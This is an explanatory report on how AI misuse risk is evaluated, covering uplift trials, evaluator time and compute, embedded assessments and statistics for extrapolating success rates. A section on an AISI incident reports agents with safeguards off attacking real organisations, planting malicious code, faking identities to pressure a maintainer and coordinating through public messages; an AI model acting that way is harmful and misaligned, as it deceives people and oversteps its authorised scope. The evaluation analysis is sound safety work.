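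Epoch AI explains that a MirrorCode attempt counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, including hidden ones that make up about a third of the total. Even the toolkit doesn't count, because it failed one test. A run that reaches its limit with 95% of the program working gets the same score as one that never produced anything useful, so it is especially important to know how many runs were stopped at their limit.

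Besides its cap of 10 billion tokens, the current leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days, and the time limit is probably tighter. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens per turn would have to complete a turn every six seconds to use 10 billion in a week. In the original experiments, which had no time limit, one attempt at a large program cost \$2,600 and ran without human help for 19 days, 12 more than the leaderboard now allows.

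## Session length and model access in human uplift trials

An agent test ends when the model runs out of turns, tokens or time, whereas in an uplift trial the person usually runs out of time first. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the longest laboratory trial of novices so far, which lasted eight weeks. Its heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, while AISI's agents can use 50 million in a single run. In practice, an uplift trial is limited by how long people work, which models they have and how well they know how to use them.

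### What an uplift trial measures

In AI evaluation, uplift usually means the change in people's performance from having access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Ideally, researchers randomly choose who gets a model and who has only the internet. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to a model. Graders score the work, preferably without knowing who had the model.

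Researchers can express the same result in several ways. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The difference is 38 percentage points, and the ratio is about 2.5. If the scores were success rates, the odds of success would be about five times as high with the model.

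The choice matters when a developer sets a threshold for uplift. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more between the two groups' scores, or a difference of at least 80 percentage points, would add significant risk, and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable. But the comparison group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the other group would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points, both below the levels Anthropic considered a significant risk.

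Opus 4 would have reached the lower line if the comparison group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have raised the ratio to 2.8. With 8 to 10 people in each group, chance could easily produce such a shift. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was close enough to the line that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

### The budgets a trial fixes

A time limit can raise or lower the measured uplift. Suppose a task takes about 10 hours with a model and about 30 hours with only the internet. A 12-hour trial would show very large uplift because only the participants with the model would finish. Trials of 8 or 40 hours would show none, since nobody would finish within 8 hours and everybody would within 40.

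The number of days matters separately from the number of hours, because cells take days to grow and people often return to a problem with new ideas after a night's sleep. In Anthropic's trials of written virology protocols, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, and people using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) warns that differences in trial conditions may explain some of the results. Chance might also explain some of them, since each group had ten people.

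Trials that run for many weeks also lose participants. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures, which lowers the success rate in both groups.

Researchers also decide which models participants can use and with what settings. Someone who can chat with only one model may do worse than a misuser who compares several or runs an agent, so restricting access tends to make measured uplift too low. A trial can also make it too high by supplying tools that the misusers of concern wouldn't have. Participants may not use all the access they are given. In the laboratory trial, those with model access could use any model from three leading developers, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

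Removing a model's safeguards shows what the model can contribute, but overstates what an ordinary customer could get from a closed model. Leaving them on can understate what a misuser could get, because the misuser may find a way around them that the participants don't. In a study that left safeguards on, however, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The study used models from 2025, and Anthropic has since added filters for advanced biology research, so a repeat might find more refusals.

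Training matters because a misuser with months to spare can learn to use a model well, while most participants get a few hours of practice at best. Pairing each participant with an expert in using AI makes up for this lack of practice, but the results then overstate what a novice working alone could do.

Most trials test people individually. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from a model, whereas organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. A trial of individuals could therefore understate how much a model would help a group. But a good team also does better than an individual when neither has a model, so a trial of teams may measure less uplift even if their plans are more dangerous.

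Zhang, whose taxonomy sorts misusers by money and time, points out that uplift results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. Zhang adds that people who rely on the results often don't know when a trial's assumptions stop holding.

### Planning trials from 2023 to 2026

The first controlled trials found little benefit from access to a model. In RAND's 2024 study, 15 teams planned a biological attack after being randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The study found no significant difference between their plans. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit, which was no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift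 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which summarises both studies, notes that early trials often had few participants.

Anthropic's acquisition trials in 2025 gave participants up to two days, with safeguards removed and search tools available. Under the same scoring guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised scores by a factor of 1.53, Sonnet 4 by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. All the participants' plans still contained critical failures. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covered.

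In 2026, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much larger planning trial, with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants had to imagine themselves as a specified attacker with a budget of \$7,500, or \$75,000 in the nuclear scenario. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, and another for six hours with an unreleased model. A third planned for six hours without the model, then came back for four more hours to revise their plans with it.

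The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved at least one measure both for people who started with it and for people who used it to revise. Both gains had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological scenario met these criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and follow-up tests no longer found material uplift.

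Any improvement in the revising group could be partly due to the extra time, because nobody revised a plan for four hours without the model. The researchers' rule partly accounts for this by also requiring a gain among people who had the model from the start, since they had the same six hours as the comparison group.

People in the trial also used the model fairly lightly. The 353 plans written or revised with its help involved 27,766 prompts and responses, or about 79 per plan, which is as many steps as an agent can take in one short run.

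### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Active Site ran the eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and offered each of them 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before the researchers assigned the groups. One group could then use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

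Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the confidence interval is wide. It is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also reached that goal about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, more people with models than without completed the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial counts against the idea that models gave novices a very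 large advantage in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that they were useless there.

More use of a model did not predict success at growing cells. Participants with model access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos may be better than text for showing someone how to handle cells. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers for the DNA task. More hours of chatting would probably not have solved either problem, although a better model or interface might have.

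Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices had between 1.5 and 13 hours per task and, when assigned to use AI, could choose among several models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold gain. The paper's headline figure of 4.16-fold is an odds ratio.

Session length also affects the study's comparison with experts. Novices had 90 minutes for each question on most of the multiple-choice tests. Experts, who could use the internet but not a model or colleagues, had 15 to 30 minutes. Where novices with models beat the experts, the extra time may explain some of their advantage.

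### Trials with trained scientists in 2026

Anthropic's newer trials mostly involve people with doctorates, because the company already treats its best models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In the virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked it for 18 possible errors, each serious enough to make the procedure fail. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. The best protocol from either group had two.

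Anthropic also had the model write five protocols working alone as an agent. These averaged 4.0 errors, slightly fewer than the protocols written by people using the model. For this task, 16 hours of a trained biologist's work apparently added little to what the model could do alone.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of AI models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning a catastrophic attack, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. The seven rated the model's help as moderate overall.

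In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imagined engineered disease. Three of the biologists had no special knowledge of plant disease, but two of their teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

That estimate suggests that 16 hours with a current model can cover months of ordinary planning, so a trial of two or three days may allow more planning than its length implies. But the exercise had no group working without AI, and nobody carried out the plans. The 72.5 days is the experts' judgement of how long the work would have taken without AI, and their individual estimates ranged from 40 to 95 days.

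### Whether longer trials find more uplift

The table sets the main recent trials side by side.

| Trial | Participants | Time | Model access | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plan (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Average score of 63%, against 25% without it |
| Laboratory tasks (2025) | 153 novices | 156 hours over 8 weeks | Several models, safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
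| Computer-based biology (2026) | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Several models, safeguards on | Accuracy of about 17%, against 5% |
| Attack plans in four fields (2026) | 527 non-experts | 6 hours, plus 4 for one group | One unreleased model | Material uplift in one field |
| Virology protocol (2026) | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | 16 hours over 3 days | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the internet group |
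| Crop protection (2026) | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | 16 hours | Claude Mythos 5 | Work estimated at 72.5 days without AI, with no comparison group |

These trials can't isolate the effect of session length, because there are few of them, and the task, participants and model all change from one to the next. The longest trial found no gain on its main measure, but its length may not be the reason. It was also the only trial in the table with physical laboratory work, and it used older models than the trials of trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

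Comparisons within a single trial are more useful. If *M*(*h*) is the average score after *h* hours with a model and *C*(*h*) is the average without one, uplift is *M*(*h*) − *C*(*h*). Extending a trial from 4 hours to 16 changes measured uplift by

[*M*(16) − *M*(4)] − [*C*(16) − *C*(4)].

Uplift therefore grows only if the extra 12 hours help people with the model more than they help people without it. If people with the model improve from 30% to 60% and people without it improve from 10% to 25%, uplift rises from 20 percentage points to 35. If people without it improve to 45% instead, uplift falls to 15 points.

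Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of session length on uplift, by asking participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. On most benchmarks, people with models kept improving while people without them stayed at about the same level. Longer sessions therefore seem to reveal more uplift on computer-based tasks that last a few hours.

The main exception was also the longest task, a 13-hour virology design problem. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, a difference that was not significant, and the scores of those with models fell slightly over time. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to search for it. Even within one study, then, uplift can depend more on the task than on session length.

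Half-hourly answers are also limited because participants could stop once they were making no progress, and because people who expect 90 minutes may plan differently from people who expect two weeks. A better trial would randomly assign both model access and session length (short or long), giving four groups. None of the trials in the table did this.

### From a few days to several months

A developer who wants to use a short trial as evidence that a model would not help a misuser with months to work has to accept roughly the following:

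1. People with the model did not do materially better in the trial.
2. The trial was large enough to detect a difference that matters.
3. It tested the parts of the project where the model would help most.
4. With months of work, people with the model would not pull further ahead.
5. Misusers are no more capable or persistent than the participants.
6. Misusers have no better model, and no better way of using it, than the participants had.

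Whether a model made a material difference depends partly on the measure, as the Opus 4 ratios show. A more common weakness is small trial size. Active Site recruited enough people to detect a rise in success from about 19% to 40%, but far fewer succeeded than it had expected. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Several of Anthropic's trials had ten or fewer people in a group. A null result from a trial that small is weak evidence about the model's effect, even over the days the trial covered.

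The choice of task can make a trial overstate or understate the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. A planning trial would overstate the danger if people plan much better with a model but still fail in the laboratory. Active Site gave everyone an equipped laboratory, so its trial couldn't show whether models help people set one up. A developer who tests only one part of the project may miss uplift in another.

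Small gains can also build up over a long project. Suppose a project has five stages, and a model raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%. A trial of one stage would find a ratio of 1.2, but the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%, a ratio of 2.5. This assumes one attempt per stage. If a misuser can retry until each stage works, the model may mainly save time, though saving a year could still keep the person from giving up or getting caught.

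Amazon's researchers tried to allow for the short sessions when grading. They told graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that a plan in brief notes could score well if its author could clearly have filled in the details. A plan that left out a crucial step still lost marks. This grading corrects for the limited time participants had to write their plans, but not for what they might have learned in another month, such as which step was missing.

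Trials with paid volunteers cannot easily measure how persistent real misusers would be. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, most participants on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results, and a committed misuser might work much harder. But many real misusers would lack the supervision, equipment and safe working conditions that trials provide, so participants may outperform some of them.

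### Whether the comparison group would catch up

More time would also help people without a model, which is a serious objection to the claim that short trials understate uplift. With several months, a determined person can read textbooks, watch demonstrations and learn from failed attempts. If they would eventually reach the same point without the model, it has only saved them time. Active Site's results give this objection some support, since the internet group did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected.

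But the objection concerns uplift, and the risk of attacks also depends on how many people succeed at all. If two months raised success from 5% to 20% without a model and from 15% to 40% with one, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2 while the gap doubled from 10 percentage points to 20. A developer that looked only at the ratio would think the danger had shrunk. The highest possible ratio also falls as the comparison group improves. Once that group averages more than about 36%, even a perfect score with the model can't reach Anthropic's 2.8.

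An absolute standard avoids this problem. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic treated a result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, regardless of how the internet group scored. This standard measures how close people are to a working protocol, but not how much of their progress is due to the model. A developer needs both the absolute score and the comparison with the internet group to determine whether a good result reflects a dangerous model or an easy task.

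The comparison group's progress also depends on the kind of work. On computer-based tasks, people without models hardly improved in the answers they gave every half hour, so there was little sign of them catching up with model users within a few hours. No trial has followed them for long enough to show whether they would catch up over several months.

### Models that change faster than trials

A longer trial gives participants a more realistic amount of time, but the models they use are more dated when the results appear. Active Site's participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Opus 4 was about nine months old when the results came out in February 2026. The researchers caution against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that leading models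 could do.

Changing the model can matter a lot even when the hours stay the same. In Anthropic's virology trials, which both gave participants 16 hours over three days, critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. A six-month trial might therefore represent a patient misuser more accurately but still underestimate the risk, because that person could switch to a better model halfway through.

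Short trials also go out of date. Anthropic ran its team exercises with Mythos 5 and later released Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on chemical and biological risk, urges the company to run larger human evaluations.

Developers could use agents to keep up with new models on written and computer-based tasks. Mythos Preview working alone had about as many critical failures as biologists using it, and models alone often beat the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. A developer could run each new model alone on the same tasks within days, then repeat the human trial less often to check that the two sets of results are still correlated. This wouldn't work for laboratory tasks as long as a person has to do them by hand.

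## Time and compute given to evaluators before a release

A developer can rerun an old test on a new model within days only if the test still works with that model. Outside evaluators usually find out whether it does during the evaluation window, the period before a release when the developer gives them access. Running the tasks takes up only part of that window.

### What has to fit into the window

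Evaluators start by connecting their scaffold to a model they have never used and checking that the tools work and the model's safeguards are off. They then debug failed tasks, and often have to read the transcript to tell whether the agent lacked the ability, the agent refused, or the scaffold garbled a command. Next, they try to elicit the model's full capabilities by testing different prompts, tools and compaction settings until scores stop improving. The main runs are worth starting only after these steps, and evaluators then have to repeat some of the runs and analyse the results.

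Suppose set-up and debugging take two working days each, one pass through the tasks takes three, and analysis takes three. That comes to ten days, which leaves an evaluator with 20 working days another ten for elicitation and repeats. An evaluator with only five days has to drop tasks or skip the debugging, and will probably reuse whatever scaffold worked for the last model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which tend to reveal only the obvious dangers.

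Most of these shortcuts lower the measured score, because an undetected bug or a poor prompt makes a model look weaker than it is. Running fewer repeats can push the score in either direction, but it also makes rare successes easy to miss. If a model completes a cyber range 30% of the time, ten attempts will almost certainly include a completion, but three attempts have about a one-in-three chance of including none. The evaluator may then report that the model can't complete the range.

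When runs are long, an evaluator who finds a fault late may not have time to repeat one. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with five days of access who finds a fault at the end of the fourth day can't repeat a run of that length before access ends.

### What evaluators have received, and what the EU Code asks for

Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get with a model before its release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, though elsewhere the paper says they had one week, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4. Evaluators with no early access have to test the public product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can use tokens, may prevent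 evaluators from collecting enough runs.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a higher standard for the developers that sign it. Evaluation teams must have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code ties the time to the risk and to how new the method is. A developer could therefore argue for less time when evaluators are rerunning a familiar test, and evaluators could argue for more when they have to invent one.

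The same terms apply to outside evaluators. A signatory has to engage them unless its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or an early search finds nobody qualified. If the search finds nobody qualified, the signatory has to treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also calls for compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, along with adequate staff and engineering support. It mentions fixing software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. But it doesn't define "adequate" in tokens or money, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a given allowance meets the standard.

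### The cost of one test suite

Running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite five times takes 355 runs, which cost about \$3,550 at an average of \$10 a run. That average comes from a subset of AISI's tasks, so the total is approximate, but even at \$60 a run it would be \$21,300. At the lower price, an evaluator could run the suite ten times, with a different scaffold or set of prompts each time, for \$35,500, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

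Rate limits can matter far more than price. Claude Opus runs on AISI's cyber range cost about \$0.85 per million tokens. At that price, \$10 buys about 12 million tokens, so one pass through the suite uses about 4.2 billion. If the developer allows 1 million tokens a minute, the pass takes almost three days of continuous running. If a bug spoils every run, the evaluator can easily find another \$3,550 to repeat the pass, but can't easily make up the lost time, which is about 40% of a seven-day window. More free tokens wouldn't help unless the developer also raised the rate limit.

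Skilled staff are also hard to add at short notice. If half of the 355 runs fail and each failure takes 30 minutes to diagnose, one person would need about 89 hours, or more than two working weeks, to read them all. Models can do some of this reading, but a person still has to check the cases that could change the verdict. The Code suggests that evaluators have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years of work in a relevant field, and few organisations can find several such people for one busy week.

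For a suite like this one, a developer that wants a better test should usually offer more days, a higher rate limit and engineers who can answer questions. Money becomes a serious constraint when tasks are much longer. A full-length MirrorCode attempt costs \$8,500, so five attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost \$850,000.

Those tasks can also take up most of the evaluation period. One MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days, which would leave nine days for everything else in a period of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but they can't split one long attempt among several machines to finish it sooner.

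Trials with people are slow and expensive too. Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial took twice the Code's example period, not counting recruitment and analysis. It offered participants almost 24,000 hours in total, which would cost about \$477,000 at an assumed wage of \$20 an hour, excluding laboratory supplies. A developer can fit a three-day planning trial into a pre-release window if it has already recruited the participants, but for a trial as long as Active Site's, it has to test an earlier model or delay the release.

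### How deeper access can save time

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level covers both what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning and without its safeguards | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
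| 2 | Also see some internal values, such as token probabilities, and train the model further on their own data | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| 3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

They think these levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code, though that is their own interpretation.

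Level 2 access can partly make up for a short testing window. Suppose a model would give one particular hazardous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read outputs would need about 10,000 samples, on average, to see it once, but one who can see the probability the model assigns to each token can calculate the chance directly. This works well for short answers but helps much less with a network attack, where too many sequences of commands could succeed for the evaluator to list them in advance.

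Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss, which matters most for models that users will be able to train themselves. But preparing the data and checking the result take time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access, and that extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. Giving evaluators more access therefore can't fully make up for giving them less time.

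### Why developers keep windows short

Developers have commercial and practical reasons to keep evaluations short. A longer evaluation may delay a release, and employees have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions throughout. Evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways to bypass the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

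Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems. A single liaison can reduce the burden on staff, shared standards can shorten negotiations, and evaluators can work on site or through an interface that never gives them the model itself. These measures do little to relieve pressure over the release date. Waiting another month puts a company at a real disadvantage if it expects a rival to launch next week, so the best answer is probably to let evaluators start earlier.

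Evaluators who start earlier may receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, that differs from the version the public gets. A developer can reasonably say that a month of work on an outdated checkpoint is worth less than a week on the final one.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint of this kind, and AISI received it only after publishing its pre-deployment results. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. This difference alone is weak evidence that the newer version was more capable. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. But only the newer version completed Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what leading models can do.

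Evaluators can avoid much of the trade-off by setting up, debugging and improving the scaffold on an early checkpoint, then repeating the main runs on the final one. The repeat is cheap for a suite like AISI's, at about \$3,550 a pass. It would still take a few days, and evaluators would have to check that prompts chosen for the early checkpoint also suit the final one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

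Since the summer of 2026, some outside evaluators have had much more time inside the leading companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late for some dangers, because companies use their models internally long before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were at a much earlier stage of development than such tests cover.

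In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions.

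METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens but didn't pay METR.

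OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with limited access and the right to explain publicly what its work could not cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

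The table compares the testing window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with four longer assessments. These include the six-week project in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and METR's joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and AISI | Anthropic | Under a week | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release |
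| METR | Four developers | 4 weeks | Risks from agents that the companies use internally |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 6 weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| METR | Anthropic | 11 weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 4 months | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors |

None of the four longer assessments measures how much a misuser could get from a model, so they don't show that testers of cyber or biological capabilities now have more than a few days before a release. But they weaken the argument that security and staffing make long testing windows impractical, since two leading developers have agreed to host outside evaluators for weeks or months. Evaluators already working inside a company could also prepare misuse tests on early checkpoints, if the developer included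 that in their work.

### The AISI incident and the pause that followed

Testing capable agents with their safeguards off is itself risky. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of 122 runs, with seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

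Agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across ten of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

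AISI lists the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, the open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation as causes, but not the length of the runs. Nobody had told the agents to stay off other organisations' systems or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. Debugging can therefore protect outsiders as well as the accuracy of the score, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

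AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. The pause lasted about two months, roughly twice the Code's 20 business days. A developer that wanted those tests on a new model in August or September would have had to wait or release the model without them.

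The new controls may also affect what the tests measure, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail an attack that a misuser's agent with an ordinary internet connection would complete. AISI is trying to keep the ranges realistic by controlling which connections an agent can make instead of blocking them all. Evaluators have to set up and check those connections for each range, which leaves less time for the runs unless they can do it before they receive the model.

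## Predicting success at budgets nobody has tested

An evaluator with a few weeks and a few thousand runs can't make as many attempts as a misuser with \$1 million, so the evaluator has to extrapolate from those runs to judge what the misuser could achieve. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly for cases where a larger budget means more attempts at the same task. They know much less about predicting what a model would do in longer attempts.

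### What zero successes show

If a model's true success rate at an attack is *p*, it has a (1 − *p*)^100 chance of failing 100 independent attempts. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so an evaluator who sees 100 failures can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. If the rate is 3%, another 100 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

The 3% is the highest success rate that fits the results reasonably well, not a best guess. An evaluator who started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would still see, after 100 failures, about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. Even that lower estimate is far from showing that the model can't carry out the attack.

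After *n* failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For ten failed attempts at a cyber range, the limit is 26%. AISI runs each capture-the-flag task five times, and if all five runs fail, the limit is 45%.

To rule out a misuser's success by counting failures, an evaluator needs far more attempts than the misuser has. Suppose the misuser can make *B* attempts, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the chance of any success is at most *ε*. If *ε* is small, the evaluator needs about 3*B*/*ε* attempts, all of them failures. For 100 attempts and a 1% chance, that is 30,000 failures, or about \$300,000 at \$10 a run. The small criminal group in Zhang's taxonomy could afford at least 5,000 runs, so the same test would take at least 1.5 million failures and cost at least \$15 million. For any misuser with a large budget, the evaluator has to assume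 something about how the chance of success grows with more attempts.

### Two suites with the same score

The average success rate on a suite of tasks is not enough to predict success at an untested budget. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each task in one suite on every attempt, while in a second suite it always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, it averages 1% on both suites. With 100 attempts per task, it solves about 63% of the first suite but still only 1% of the second.

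An evaluator can tell the suites apart by running each task again and recording which ones the model solves. If each suite has 1,000 tasks, the model solves about ten in each pass. In the all-or-nothing suite, it solves the same ten every time. In the uniform suite, two passes will probably have no solved task in common. This takes only one extra pass, but it works well here because the suites are large. A developer with a dozen hazardous tasks would probably see no successes in either pass.

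### Fitting the spread of success rates

Real suites usually fall between these extremes, with a few easy tasks and many that the model hardly ever solves. If *f*(*p*) describes how common each success rate *p* is, the expected share of tasks solved within *k* attempts is

*S*(*k*) = 1 − ∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A common choice for *f* is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*. The average success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the smaller the two parameters are for a given average, the more the tasks differ. With this choice, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is a simple product:

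1 − *S*(*k*) = [*β*/(*α* + *β*)] × [(*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1)] × … × [(*β* + *k* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *k* − 1)].

The table compares the two extreme suites with a third, where *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 9.9. The average success rate in that suite is also 1%, but half of its tasks have a rate below about 1 in 16,000.

| Attempts per task | Uniform suite | Beta distribution | All-or-nothing suite |
|---|---|---|---|
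| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

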